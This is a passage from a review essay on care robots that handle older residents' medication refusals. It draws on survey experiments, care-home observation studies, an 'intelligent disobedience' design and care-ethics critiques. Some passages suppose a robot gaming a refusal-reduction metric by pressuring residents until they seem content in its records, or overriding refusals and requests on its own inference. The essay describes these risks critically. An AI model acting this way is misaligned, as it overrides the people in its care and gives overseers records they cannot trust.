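The refusal in the story is unusually easy to respect because the drug isn't indispensable. Respecting it also means disobeying an order, and Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have approved of the disobedience itself. The Andersons' scenarios involve a competent adult, but this patient is in involuntary treatment and may or may not be able to make this decision. The story gives no reason for the refusal. The wording also differs slightly, in that the human nurse "decides" to use force while the robot "calculates" that force is better, which may make the robot seem colder.

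### When people judge the robot and the nurse alike

In a later experiment, 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, read a gentler story that describes no physical force. Lena, again either a nurse or a robot, cares for a woman at home who has a physical illness but no cognitive problems. The woman refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena describes either the benefits of taking it or the harms of not taking it, then either respects the woman's decision or rejects it and says, "you will have to take the medication". The story has eight versions, one for each combination of carer, message and response.

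The table shows average ratings out of 7. A dash means there was no clear difference.

| | Respects refusal | Rejects refusal | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptance | 5.16 | 4.54 | – | – |
| Moral responsibility | – | – | 4.44 | 3.30 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 | 4.28 | 3.98 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 | – | – |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 | – | – |

Participants again preferred the carer who respected the refusal, but this time they judged the robot no more harshly than the nurse for overriding the refusal. The absence of force is the obvious explanation, but the patient, the countries and the wording had also changed, and even the human nurse followed instructions from an AI system. An experiment that varied only the use of force would show whether it explains the difference.

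Participants rated the carer who rejected the refusal as colder and less morally acceptable, but slightly more competent and trustworthy. The advantage in trust appeared only when Lena had talked about the benefits of the medicine (5.54 against 5.01). When she had talked about the harms, trust was about the same for both decisions. A manufacturer that wanted its robot to seem trustworthy could therefore use these results to justify a robot that emphasizes a medicine's benefits and overrides refusals.

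*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), by Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, reports eight experiments, with 5,837 participants, on whether people judge AI doctors more strictly than human doctors in end-of-life decisions. Participants approved less when an AI doctor withdrew life support from a patient in a coma than when a human doctor did. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept the patient on life support, and also when a conscious patient had asked to die. Doubts about the AI's competence and its ability to explain itself accounted for part of the difference.

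Together, the experiments suggest that people judge a machine most harshly when it does something drastic that the patient hasn't asked for. This pattern is tentative. The team calls the euthanasia experiments exploratory because none of its hypotheses held up consistently, and says that no existing theory predicts when the difference will appear.

Even so, the pattern is relevant to how designers choose a robot's principles. *Are Robots to be Created in Our Own Image?* (Vanderelst, Jorgenson and Willems, 2023) points out that work on artificial morality tacitly assumes that people hold robots and humans to the same ethical standards. The Andersons relied on a similar assumption when they gave EthEl a principle meant for health workers. That may be harmless for a robot that only sends messages, but if the robot could use force, people might not accept from it a principle that they accept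 from a nurse.

### Writing a robot's rules from a survey

Vanderelst and Willems wanted to know whether people agree enough for designers to take a robot's rules directly from a survey. They asked 223 people in the United States (median age 34) about a patient called Annie who refuses her medicine. Without it, she will develop one of eight non-fatal conditions, ranging from very mild to severely disabling.

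The respondents first ranked 12 possible responses by how much each would violate Annie's privacy or autonomy. The list ran from repeating the request to physically restraining her. For each condition, the respondents then marked the responses they considered permissible.

On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the rankings scored 0.37 for privacy and 0.64 for autonomy. Overall agreement about which responses were permissible was mediocre too, but it was strong in some cases. In about half of the combinations of response and condition, more than 75 percent of respondents gave the same answer. Vanderelst and Willems drew five rules from these areas of agreement:

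- Always repeat the request.
- Never restrain the patient.
- If the patient would develop acute schizophrenia, always do something.
- If the condition is severe, record the refusal and tell the doctor or someone the patient trusts.
- If the condition is less severe, never restrict the patient's autonomy.

They concluded that surveys are a quick, cheap and transparent way to find rules, and should be used alongside other methods. Anyone can read the resulting rules and dispute them, and the rules don't depend on a few ethicists. The rules are also close to what EthEl does, which is to repeat a reminder and report sooner when more harm is at stake.

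But respondents agreed only on the easier questions. They disagreed about minor intrusions on privacy when the condition was mild, and about how far the robot could restrict Annie when it was severe. Vanderelst and Willems had written in the survey invitation that robots might need "substantial tuning by the user" if responses varied widely. By that standard, a care home could ban robots from restraining any resident, but would have to let each resident choose whether the robot reports a skipped blood pressure tablet. Vanderelst and Willems expect people to agree more about a real robot in a specific setting, but they have not yet shown this.

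Some of the rules also go further than the answers support. Respondents said what the robot may do, so their answers justify "the robot may repeat the request" but not "always repeat the request". A respondent can find a second reminder acceptable without wanting every resident to get one.

Survey respondents were not told why Annie refused or whether she was able to decide. When the condition was acute schizophrenia, some may have assumed that she wasn't, so their support for doing something could have come from doubts about her capacity rather than from the severity of the illness. The rule drawn from their answers would still apply to a woman who had discussed the risk with her psychiatrist and decided to accept it.

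### What older people and care staff put first

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, give the clearest argument for putting autonomy first. Their framework for robots in the homes of frail older people who can still make their own decisions ranks autonomy above both safety and social contact. They argue that older people are no less adult than younger people, and since nobody takes away a forgetful 40-year-old's right to run their own life, forgetfulness alone is no reason to take it from an 80-year-old. That right includes making mistakes and living with the consequences.

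This leads to a different design from EthEl's. If tablets are still in the box, a sensor should alert the person meant to take them rather than a distant carer, and that person can then decide what to do. Someone who falls but feels able to cope may also decide that it isn't an emergency.

Sorell and Draper do accept limits on obedience. In their example, a lifting robot should refuse a user's request to be dropped over a balcony, because it normally couldn't tell whether the request was competent and autonomous. This reasoning doesn't justify overriding a refusal of insulin, even though the robot can't judge that decision either. The robot would have to act on the person's body, whereas it can decline to drop someone by doing nothing. Its uncertainty would at most justify calling someone who can ask the person about the refusal.

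Draper and Sorell later presented conflicts of this kind to focus groups of older people and their formal and informal carers. According to *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, participants confirmed that autonomy came first, except when safety was at risk. They preferred to resolve disagreements through compromise, persuasion and negotiation. They also saw a role for agreements made between users and providers before the robot arrives, similar to the prior consent that Hooker and Kim require.

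Residents and staff are most likely to disagree about the exception for safety. The people interviewed for *Which Values Matter* all accepted that a resident may refuse therapy, but they agreed less about residents who wanted to walk back from a session without the robot. One resident was reluctant to tell the robot where to go, and another did not want to burden it. A caregiver replied that "safety comes first" in this case, because some residents cannot judge the danger and should not always be allowed to go alone.

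How researchers ask about values also affects how important autonomy appears. Across the interviews and group discussions, participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individuality, trust and safety, while autonomy ranked much lower. A designer who weighted a robot's values by counting mentions would give autonomy very little weight, even though the same people put it first when a resident refused therapy. Only five of the 23 people recruited were residents, so the count would mostly reflect the views of staff and others.

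Staff who look after older people may also disagree with each other. *Which Values Matter* describes research by Kim and colleagues, who asked caregivers and medical staff about a camera that detects falls in the bathroom. The medical staff wanted to respect an older person's request to stop filming, while the caregivers saw watching as part of their duty. But the two groups reached similar decisions about a person who ignored a robot's medication reminders.

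### Who should have the last step

In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support*, You and Zhou (2026) had people try a medication system instead of reading about one. The system recognized medicines and recorded when people took them. One version prompted the user to confirm each record, another recorded the dose automatically but let the user undo it, and the third was fully automatic. Participants used empty containers or placebos to simulate taking a dose on time, taking one late and taking the wrong medicine.

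Of the 53 people recruited, 32 compared all three versions. You and Zhou also interviewed 11 older adults. The ratings in the table are out of 5, and the rating for control comes from 27 people.

| | Confirm first | Automatic with undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first by the 32 participants | 12 | 17 | 3 |
| Autonomy and control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Safety and reassurance | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
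| Interruption (higher is worse) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |
| Preferred by the 11 older interviewees | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The fully automatic version interrupted people least, but they trusted it less and felt less in control. The older interviewees were more divided. Some of those who preferred full automation had poor memory, weak eyesight or shaky hands, and for them each confirmation was another task. Others wanted to confirm everything because they worried about where their data went. A care home that chose the version with the best average rating would suit neither group especially well.

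The experiment did not include anyone who refused a medicine, but it shows how easily a system could miss a refusal. You and Zhou warn that people may mistake opening a medicine container for taking the medicine. Suppose a resident picks up her tablet, changes her mind and puts it back. A fully automatic system might record the dose as taken, and nobody would find out that she had refused. An undo button would help with that record, but not with a message that a nurse has already read, so the robot would need to ask or wait before sending messages.

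### Whether approval should set the weights

Only part of this evidence comes from people who would live with the robot, including the Finnish residents and some of the interviewees in the other studies. Most participants in the experiments were younger people judging a stranger described in a few lines of text. In the Brazilian and Portuguese sample, whose average age was 39, only 11.5 percent had ever needed care themselves. Someone who reads about Lena for a few minutes does not experience a tenth reminder, the shame of hearing a robot report them, or a stroke after the robot has respected their refusal.

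The experiments also leave out the hardest case, refusal of life-saving medicine. The drug in the Finnish story isn't indispensable, Annie's conditions are not fatal, and the Brazilian and Portuguese participants did not learn how serious the woman's illness was. None of these experiments tests Pontier and Hoorn's suspicion about laypeople and life-saving medicine, so a designer can't use them to judge how much weight the public would give to a competent resident's refusal of insulin.

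There are still good reasons to survey the public. Ethicists supplied the verdicts used to train the Andersons' systems and the ratings used to test the tunable medication robot. A survey can show whether many other people find an expert's rule intolerable, and it gives families and future residents some say before a manufacturer sets the rules.

But approval can change even when the robot treats the resident the same way. It falls if the patient happens to die the next day. Trust can also shift, as the carer who did not accept the refusal seemed most trustworthy when she had talked about the medicine's benefits. If people accept an AI's decision more readily because it can explain itself, a manufacturer could raise its ratings with better explanations and keep overriding the same refusals. Designers who turned approval directly into weights would reward this.

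A majority also has less authority over a person's refusal than over a shared matter, such as how fast robots may move in the corridor. If 75 percent of residents in a hypothetical care home of 40 accept a rule, the other ten must live under a rule they reject. When the rule is about each resident's own medication, the 30 who accept it lose nothing by letting those ten choose differently.

Public judgment is therefore more useful for setting limits and defaults than weights. The strong agreement against physical restraint supports a fixed ban that no health score could outweigh. Agreement about serious illness supports telling a doctor by default, as long as a resident who understands the risk can arrange something else in advance. Within those limits, the care home should ask the resident what she wants. Designers who want to know how ten reminders feel should ask people who have received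 them.

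## What refusals look like in care homes, and what the test scenarios leave out

In the surveys and the Andersons' training cases, a patient turns down a particular treatment and everyone understands that she has refused. Researchers who have watched or filmed carers at work, or studied medication records, describe refusals that are much harder to recognize. Most of them studied people with dementia, and several did their research in hospitals, so their findings don't apply directly to a competent resident of a care home.

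### How often people refuse

*Medication omission rates in New Zealand residential aged care homes* (Garratt, Kerse and colleagues, 2020) covers 13 months of electronic records from 374 homes with 11,015 residents. Residents missed 2.9 percent of nearly 32 million doses, and staff recorded about a third of the missed doses as refused, which is roughly one in every hundred doses due. The average resident was due almost ten doses a day, so a home of 40 people would have about four refusals a day.

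Only about a third of residents refused even one dose during the period, so staff would often be dealing with refusals from the same people.

The records also leave out refusals that didn't last. New Zealand guidance tells staff to offer a refused drug up to three times, and a dose taken on a later attempt counts as given. Staff are supposed to record a reason, but 48 percent of all missed doses had no comment. A designer could therefore learn from these records how often residents refuse, but little about why.

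Refusals of care in general, including washing and dressing, are more common. In *Behavioral symptoms of dementia and psychotropic use during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Yoon, Kissi-Twum and colleagues (2026) studied nursing home residents with dementia in three US states. Staff recorded 18.0 percent of them as resisting care in 2019 and 17.2 percent in 2020. Each assessment covered only the previous seven days.

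Researchers who watch care directly find still more:

- Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *Nurturing Attentiveness*, filmed 14 people with advanced dementia in English care homes and family homes. Refusals occurred in 32 percent of the five-minute sections, although the caregivers had chosen activities they thought the person wouldn't mind.
- Shaw, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Rejection of Care in Hospitalized Persons Living With Dementia*, observed 88 encounters in a US hospital and found refusals in 48.9 percent.
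- O’Brien, Beeke and colleagues, in *When people living with dementia say ‘no’*, filmed 41 encounters in a British hospital. Patients refused something in 28 of them, often repeatedly.
- Featherstone, Northcott and colleagues (2019), in *Refusal and resistance to care by people living with dementia*, spent 155 days on ten hospital wards in England and Wales. Every patient with dementia they observed resisted care at some point.

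The figures differ so much partly because they count different things, from single doses to whole hospital stays. Hospital patients are also ill and in an unfamiliar place, so they may refuse more often than people in a care home.

### From a closed mouth to an empty pot

Backhouse and colleagues used a scale that lists 13 kinds of refusal, including saying no, turning away, pushing or pulling away, grabbing an object or a person, hitting or kicking, crying, screaming, and clenching the mouth. Saying no was the most common kind in care homes, and pushing away was the most common in family homes.

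O'Brien and colleagues found that some patients explained their refusals, saying they couldn't do what staff asked, didn't want to, or saw no need for it. One woman with her arm in plaster denied that she had broken it. Other patients didn't respond at all, and neither the staff nor the researchers could tell whether they were refusing, were unable to respond, or hadn't understood. The researchers left these silences out of their analysis, but a care robot would need a way to respond to them.

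Patients also hide their refusals. Featherstone and colleagues describe a 95-year-old man with a broken hip who wanted to save his painkillers for later. Staff urged him to take them at once, so he put them in his mouth, sipped his drink, and quietly spat them onto the floor. He might not have hidden his refusal from a robot that let him wait.

Refusal and agreement can also be mixed. In one of the videos that Backhouse and colleagues analyzed, a woman's family carer wanted to clean her teeth. The woman told the carer to be quick, held the toothbrush for a moment and opened her mouth, but she also let go of the brush twice and twice said she didn't want to do it. The carer continued, and the woman shouted at her to stop. After two minutes the woman walked out with her teeth uncleaned.

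Other episodes last much longer. The hospital encounters that O'Brien and colleagues filmed averaged nine minutes and lasted up to 31. *‘You can’t just put somebody in a situation with no armour’* (2021), a study of homecare in England, describes a client called Beatrice who had been distressed for 25 minutes. Her family and social workers had decided that she must stay in bed. She pushed away a drink, shouted to be left alone, and kept asking to go to the toilet. A robot that recorded only "drink refused" would have missed her request for the toilet.

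Some refusals end when staff give up and make a note. Others end when someone puts the tablet in the patient's mouth anyway, which was the most common way of giving medication to people with dementia on the wards that Featherstone and colleagues studied. One nurse used a teaspoon to pry open the mouth of a man who had spat his tablets out.

### Two tablets and a spoonful of custard

Featherstone and colleagues recorded an episode that shows how much a robot would have to work out. The patient was a 96-year-old woman with a fractured hip. The last two columns of the table are interpretations, not part of the field notes.

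| What happened | Was it a refusal, and of what? | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| A healthcare assistant moved to wipe food from her mouth. She asked why, and made it clear that she disliked it. | Yes, of the wiping | She hadn't noticed the food |
| A nurse brought two tablets. The assistant asked to put one in her mouth, and she said no. | Yes, of the tablet or of a hand near her mouth | She was still annoyed about the wiping |
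| The assistant suggested taking it with dessert, and she seemed to agree. | Apparently not, but she may have agreed only to dessert | She wanted some custard |
| The assistant held out a spoonful of custard with the tablet on top, and she said no. | Yes, of the tablet, the custard or being fed | She saw the tablet |
| The assistant said the medicine would help and got the tablet just into her mouth. She spat it out and called the assistant "a bloody nuisance". | Yes, of the tablet and probably of the assistant | She had already said no twice |
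| The assistant tried the second tablet, failed, and threw it away like the first. | Yes, probably of everything | She was distressed |
| Some time later, the nurse saw the empty pot and cleared it away, apparently assuming that she had taken both tablets. | Nothing visible | None |

A robot that scores duties needs one action, one refusal and a harm score for each drug. In this case, it would first have to decide whether her apparent agreement about dessert canceled the first "no". If so, the robot could treat the spoonful as care she had accepted; otherwise, the spoonful was already an attempt to get around her refusal.

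She could also have refused because of something that happened earlier. Two days before, a woman of the same age with the same injury, apparently the same patient, had whimpered in pain as an assistant tried to take her blood pressure. The cuff hurt her thin arm, and she grew more afraid of staff with each repeated measurement. If this was the same woman, her refusal may have been unrelated to the tablet.

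The field notes don't name the drugs, so a reader can't judge how harmful it was to miss them. A robot like EthEl would have the doctor's entries for each drug. But if it relied on a sensor in the pot, it would make the same mistake as the nurse and never send a message.

### Where the standard dilemma is too simple

The Andersons' medication dilemma assumes a competent adult, a spoken and final answer, known harm, two or three possible actions, and a robot that did not cause the refusal. Evidence from wards and care homes casts doubt on all five assumptions.

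The designers were most open about assuming competence, since their original cases concerned competent patients. Among the nursing home residents with dementia that Yoon and colleagues studied in 2019, 57 percent had severe cognitive impairment and 17 percent had intact cognition. These figures don't show which residents could decide whether to take a particular tablet. In *Overview of Practical Applications of Healthcare Ethics for Older Adults*, Budd and Mlinac (2025) write that clinicians should presume a patient has capacity, even with dementia, until they have verified otherwise.

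People without dementia also refuse help. In New Zealand, residents in ordinary rest-home care refused an average of 1.03 of every 100 doses of medicine, compared with 1.37 in residential dementia care. Some of the rest-home residents may also have had dementia, but the small difference suggests that competent residents refuse medicine fairly often too. The dilemma in MedEthEx does occur in care homes, but it covers only part of what a care robot would face.

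The second assumption is that the answer is spoken and final. O'Brien and colleagues filmed a man agreeing to a shave he had declined from another nurse earlier that morning. Budd and Mlinac also say that a patient's first refusal need not end the discussion, provided that clinicians persuade with reasons and never use threats or deception. They advise looking for causes that can be addressed, such as depression or mistrust.

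A person's agreement may not be final either. Featherstone and colleagues describe a man with dementia who needed a blood transfusion before he could return to his care home. He agreed each time staff connected the tube, but later forgot what it was and pulled it out, once so that he could put a sandwich in the bin. His doctor would not restrain him or classify him as refusing. A robot that counted each removal as a refusal would weigh his autonomy against his health, even though his doctor thought he had consented and then forgotten.

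The third assumption, known harm, covers only the harm of a missed dose. EthEl's entry form has no place for the harm of asking again. After the episode with the custard, the woman refused all care for the rest of the shift.

An invented example shows how this could change the decision. Suppose missing the tablets would do 1 point of harm. Pressing her to take them works half the time, but there is also a 30 percent chance that she will refuse food and drink all day, which would do 2 points of harm. Pressing her would do 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1 points of harm on average, compared with 1 point for accepting her refusal, so it would be the worse choice even if the robot gave no weight to her wishes.

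Carers also have more than two or three options. They can wait, change the time, ask a colleague to try, or let the person do the task herself. In one video of successful care from Backhouse and colleagues, a care worker handed a resident her toothbrush and mimed brushing, then stood back while she cleaned her own teeth. The Andersons' later robot could choose among six actions, but only reminding, warning and notifying were responses to a refused drug. If a resident would take her tablet from another nurse in half an hour, nobody has to decide whether her autonomy outweighs her health.

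*How do family carers and care-home staff manage refusals* (Backhouse, Jeon and colleagues, 2022) drew on interviews with 32 caregivers and found that their strategies were based on knowing the person. A robot could store some of that knowledge, such as a preference for taking tablets after breakfast, but someone would have to notice the preference first.

### When the carer causes the refusal

The fifth assumption may be the most misleading. Featherstone and colleagues concluded that resistance was typically a response to how the ward organized and delivered care, although staff usually attributed it to dementia. In one example, a 95-year-old man was slowly eating his lunch without help. He resisted only when an assistant sat down close to him, took over and tried to feed him, at which point he shook his head and crossed his arms.

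Residents may also resist care because of elderspeak, which means talking to older people as if they were small children. *Attention to Elderspeak* (2026) cites observational studies in which residents had twice the odds of resisting care when carers used it. A resident who would otherwise resist one time in four would then resist two times in five. But carers may also use more elderspeak with someone who is already upset, so these studies can't establish how much of the resistance it causes. Shaw and colleagues found at least some elderspeak in 96.6 percent of the encounters they observed, which left very few without it for comparison.

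Backhouse, Killett and colleagues (2022), in *What are the factors associated with people with advanced dementia refusing assistance*, studied 130 people and found that those who could do more for themselves refused less. They may have needed less help and so had fewer occasions to refuse it, or their illness may have been less advanced.

O'Brien and colleagues compared requests that patients refused with requests they accepted. Patients often refused when staff asked tentatively, as when a nurse said she was "just wondering" whether she could help. They were more likely to accept when staff sounded entitled to ask and made the task seem small. The nurse who succeeded with the shave told the man they were going to have a quick one, then asked if that was all right. Patients agreed every time staff announced a task and then asked a question of this kind.

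The researchers suggest that a tentative request may fail to convey that the care is important, which is a good reason for a robot to explain clearly why it has brought a tablet. But a confident announcement makes it hard for a resident to refuse. If designers rewarded a robot for reducing refusals, it could learn to announce every dose confidently, and residents would appear content in its records whether or not they wanted the drug.

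A system that scores duties makes ethical choices before anyone refuses. EthEl's principle helps it decide when to remind a resident, but the duties don't cover how it words the reminder, how close it stands or whether it interrupts her lunch.

### The care home in the ICRA Roboethics Challenge

Some roboticists have tried to use fuller scenarios. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes the team's entry to a competition linked to a major robotics conference. In the scenario, a resident called Mohammed has breathing problems and depression. He misses smoking, which the home forbids, and asks a robot to fetch a bag that may contain cigarettes.

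Their design takes its name from the training of guide dogs, which learn to disobey unsafe commands. The robot works through five steps:

1. It starts from fixed objectives, here the health and safety of people in the home.
2. It identifies what Mohammed wants now, which is to relax.
3. It works out how he plans to do this. It offers him chewing gum that is already in the room. When he insists on the bag, it infers that he wants to smoke.
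4. It checks his plan against the fixed objectives. Smoking could worsen his breathing, but refusing could worsen his depression.
5. It declines to fetch the bag, gives a reason, and suggests gum, meditation or talking to a nurse.

This scenario involves more than a choice between notifying and not notifying. Mohammed has a history and an unstated reason, and the robot has to consider how its wording will affect him. However, the main refusal is the robot's. Mohammed refuses only the gum, and the robot treats that as evidence of a hidden motive.

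Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the inference could be wrong, because the bag might contain a phone that Mohammed wants for entertainment. They also assume that he shares the robot's aim of protecting his health, though he might prefer to smoke if the choice were his. Designers must decide when the robot should disobey, and the design gives no explicit guidance for cases where several people have conflicting aims.

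The proposed tests are simulations and a video game in which one person plays the resident and another plays the robot. The game could show which responses people find reasonable, but a player who has read Mohammed's medical profile already knows much of what a real robot would have to find out.

### What a fair test would record

Tests of the main systems have also used written questions, a simulated resident and videos of staged conversations in place of a real resident refusing help. None of these tests could show whether a system would recognize a refusal like the one with the custard, or whether its response would make things worse.

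Researchers have had little evidence for designing a better test. *Iatrogenesis in the Context of Residential Dementia Care* (2022), an article about harm caused by care itself, describes knowledge of how residents express refusal as "primarily anecdotal". More recent video studies offer a starting point. In *Caregiving Approaches to Resistive Behaviors Among Persons Living With Dementia* (2023), Lee, Lee and Park analyzed 107 videos of 24 residents and 34 caregivers, and coded what the caregivers did immediately after a resident resisted.

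A test could start with recordings like these. Researchers would stop each video at the first sign of reluctance and ask the system what was happening and what it would do. They would probably need to make new recordings, since Backhouse and colleagues cannot share theirs for ethical reasons. Next, the system could run silently while a nurse gave out the medicine, so that researchers could compare its advice with what the nurse did. It would make sense to let the robot approach residents only after both stages, with a member of staff ready to step in.

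For each episode, the researchers would need to record:

- what the carer or robot said and did just before the refusal;
- what the resident said and did, including silence;
- what the system thought she was refusing, and the scores it gave;
- her reason, if anyone found out;
- what the system did next, and how long the episode lasted;
- whether she swallowed the drug;
- how she ate, drank and accepted care for the rest of the day.

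At least two people should judge independently whether each episode was a refusal. When Backhouse and colleagues did this, their raters agreed strongly about how long refusals lasted but only moderately about how intense they were. If trained observers disagree about intensity, a robot's intensity score should be treated with caution.

The test would also need refusals from enough residents. At the New Zealand rate, a home of 40 people would produce 100 refused doses in about 25 days, but most could come from a few people. A system might do well by learning those few people's habits and still misread everyone else. The test should include competent residents, who can say afterwards whether the robot understood them, and residents who can't explain themselves.

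Evaluators should then compare the robot's results with those of the home's own staff. A robot that misses some refusals may still be an improvement if nurses miss more, but only if residents are no more frightened of the robot than of the nurses.

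## The objection from care ethics

Care ethicists would object that much of what matters has already happened by the time a resident turns down a reminder and EthEl begins to weigh the refusal. They hold that morality starts from relationships between people who depend on one another, and that acting well requires attention to a particular person more than obedience to general principles. The approach grew out of work in the 1980s by the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings, among others.

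The political theorist Joan Tronto developed the version of care ethics that has most influenced the design of care robots. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues, 2021) sets out her four phases of care and the moral quality that goes with each. The last column of the table gives an invented example in which a resident has refused a tablet.

| Phase | Moral quality | What the carer does |
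|---|---|---|
| Caring about: noticing a need | Attentiveness | Sees that she winces when she swallows |
| Taking care of: accepting responsibility for the need | Responsibility | Asks the pharmacist about a liquid version instead of leaving it to the next shift |
| Caregiving: doing the work, in contact with the person | Competence | Measures the dose correctly and gives her time to drink it |
| Care-receiving: seeing how the person responds | Responsiveness | Checks whether she found it easier |

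Tronto argues that carers who ignore the fourth phase, care-receiving, can no longer judge how good their care is. On this account, a refusal is part of the care, because the carer learns from it how the person has received that care. In MedEthEx, by contrast, a refusal adds a point or two to one side of a comparison.

### What a score leaves out

These ideas support an argument against robots that weigh duties:

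1. What a refusal means depends on the two people involved and what has already passed between them.
2. A good carer responds to that meaning.
3. A robot that scores a refusal on autonomy and compares it with harm gives it the same score whoever made the offer and whatever came before.
4. The score therefore leaves out what a good carer responds to, and no change to the weights can put it back.

The first premise is true of many refusals. The woman who spat out the tablet served on her custard, for example, had just objected to having her mouth wiped. But when a resident has decided, after weeks of thought, to stop taking a heart drug, her refusal means the same thing whoever brings the drug. Treating it as a comment on the relationship would mean not listening to her.

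The third premise describes the Andersons' systems fairly, though designers could partly fix the problem. An ethicist using GenEth could add a feature such as "she has just quarreled with the person offering the drug". But someone would have to anticipate the quarrel, and the best response to one is usually to send someone else, which has little to do with how much weight the resident's refusal should have. The argument is therefore strong against a robot that can only accept or report a refusal, but weaker against one that can ask what is wrong or tell the nurse what happened just before the refusal.

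### Lifting a patient

The philosopher Aimee van Wynsberghe turned Tronto's four qualities into a method for designing robots, called care-centered value sensitive design. The University of Twente's *Designing robots with care*, an article about her doctorate, lists five things to consider: the context, the care practice, the people involved, the type of robot and its capabilities, and how care values show up in the task.

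Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, use the example of lifting a patient out of bed. If only the goal matters, lifting means getting someone safely into a wheelchair with the right angle, speed and force. But during the lift, the nurse also makes eye contact, notices changes in the patient's condition, and earns the trust of someone who is physically vulnerable. They argue that patients need this trust later, to be honest about their symptoms and to take their medication.

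If Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe are right, a lifting robot could cause refusals when it isn't present. A nurse who no longer gets a resident up in the morning may be almost a stranger when she brings the ten o'clock tablet, and may not know why the resident says no. They give no measurements of this effect, but it is plausible, and EthEl could not account for it using its duties.

Some people see being lifted simply as a way of getting from one place to another, and may prefer a machine. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe would let older people choose between a nurse and a robot, although they accept that a nursing home can't meet every preference. They also warn that once homes have bought robots to save money, residents who want a human may no longer have that option.

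In some tasks, designers can separate the part that needs a human from the part that doesn't. Nurses on children's cancer wards collect urine to test for traces of chemotherapy drugs, which can harm the nurses through their skin. Van Wynsberghe's proposed "wee-bot" would take over the collecting:

1. The robot travels to the child's room and waits for a nurse to confirm that she is there.
2. It takes the sample from the toilet or a waste container, never from the child's body.
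3. It returns to the nurse, who decides whether the robot should analyze the sample or carry it to the laboratory.
4. The nurse remains responsible for getting the results to the cancer specialist.

A medication robot built on this pattern would bring the right tablets to the door, and a nurse would offer them. Because the robot would never have to judge a refusal, the design fully answers the objection. But it saves the nurse little more than the trip to fetch the tablets, and it is no use to someone who lives at home without a nurse nearby.

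### Care values in a robot's code

In the master's thesis *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, Landuyt (2026) applied van Wynsberghe's method at a robotics company. The project concerned how a wheeled robot moves around people and did not involve refusals, but it shows what can happen to care values when engineers have to program them.

Landuyt interviewed 19 engineers and caregivers and found that they used the same words differently. Nurses used "responsiveness" to mean that a patient feels heard, while engineers used it to mean that the machine signals when someone presses a button. A medication robot that beeped and recorded "refused" would be responsive by the engineers' definition.

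Landuyt then translated the values into technical requirements. For responsiveness, the requirement was that people could tell from the robot's movements where it was going. The robot could slide sideways, but people found this hard to predict, so Landuyt made it turn before it moved, although this made it somewhat less efficient.

The navigation software that Landuyt adapted already contained fixed weights, 11 for keeping to a considerate path and 2 for progress toward the destination. No nurse had chosen that ratio. Even a project that began with care ethics ended up using weights, though Landuyt did find and publish them.

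Twenty people, including care receivers, caregivers and managers, compared the robot's behavior in different settings. The same movements seemed safe to them in a hospital but rude in a care home. The sample is small, but the result supports the claim in KIVI's slides, *Care Centered Value Sensitive Design*, that the setting changes how people interpret and rank values. It also gives reason to doubt that a principle learned from hospital cases, like EthEl's, will suit a care home.

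Pirni and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn from the approval and disapproval of the people around it. They call this "synthetic sensitivity", since the robot would adjust to people's feelings without having any. If a resident refused a tablet, the outcome would depend on whose approval the robot had learned from. A robot that learned from the resident might stop bringing the tablet, while one that learned from a busy nurse might become good at pressing the resident until they gave in.

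### What human carers lose

Vallor (2011), in *Carebots and Caregivers*, argues that caring is also valuable for the person who does it, and that this value must be weighed alongside a robot's effects on the people it looks after. Through caring, people develop practical skills and learn empathy. One of these skills is handling a refusal well, which a nurse learns partly by getting it wrong. If a robot deals with the easy refusals and calls the nurse only when a resident still refuses after two reminders, the nurse gets less practice and mostly meets residents who are already annoyed.

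Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, draw on Vallor's work to warn that people who leave moral decisions to machines may become worse at making them. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) contains separate replies from eight researchers. In his, Adam Poulsen compares this warning to Socrates' fear that writing would make people forgetful, and adds that people will always have one another to practice on. That is true of morality in general, but a nurse who is considerate to colleagues can still be out of practice with a frightened resident. Neither side offers evidence from care homes.

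Residents have no duty to give nurses practice, so Vallor's concern about carers losing skills carries most weight where those skills would later benefit the people in their care. Vallor also thinks that robots might sustain or enrich caring in some contexts. *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* draws on nursing theory to make a similar point. It argues that robots cannot care in the full sense, but that staff may have more time for patients if robots take over routine tasks. That depends on whether the employer leaves staff that time or cuts jobs.

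Human care can also be worse than care ethicists sometimes imply. In *Designing robots with care*, the thesis behind the method, van Wynsberghe acknowledges that some carers abuse patients and that no human can be available around the clock. A resident might reasonably choose the robot if her only alternative is an exhausted carer who shouts at her.

### Who decided that the robot would ask

In *Aging 4.0?*, Schicktanz and Schweda (2021) criticize the four principles of biomedical ethics for a different reason. In medicine, respecting autonomy mainly means getting a patient's informed consent to a planned treatment. But a care robot may be part of someone's home life all day, and Schicktanz and Schweda want designers to see its users as citizens with rights, not only as patients.

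A review of more than 500 articles on technology for older people found that most of the technologies had been developed without any explicit ethical consideration. Where developers did consider ethics, they considered autonomy most often, followed by the other three principles of biomedical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence and justice), and privacy least often. The four principles still shape the field. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen et al., 2025), a review of 248 publications, used them, plus explicability, to define what counted as an ethical aspect.

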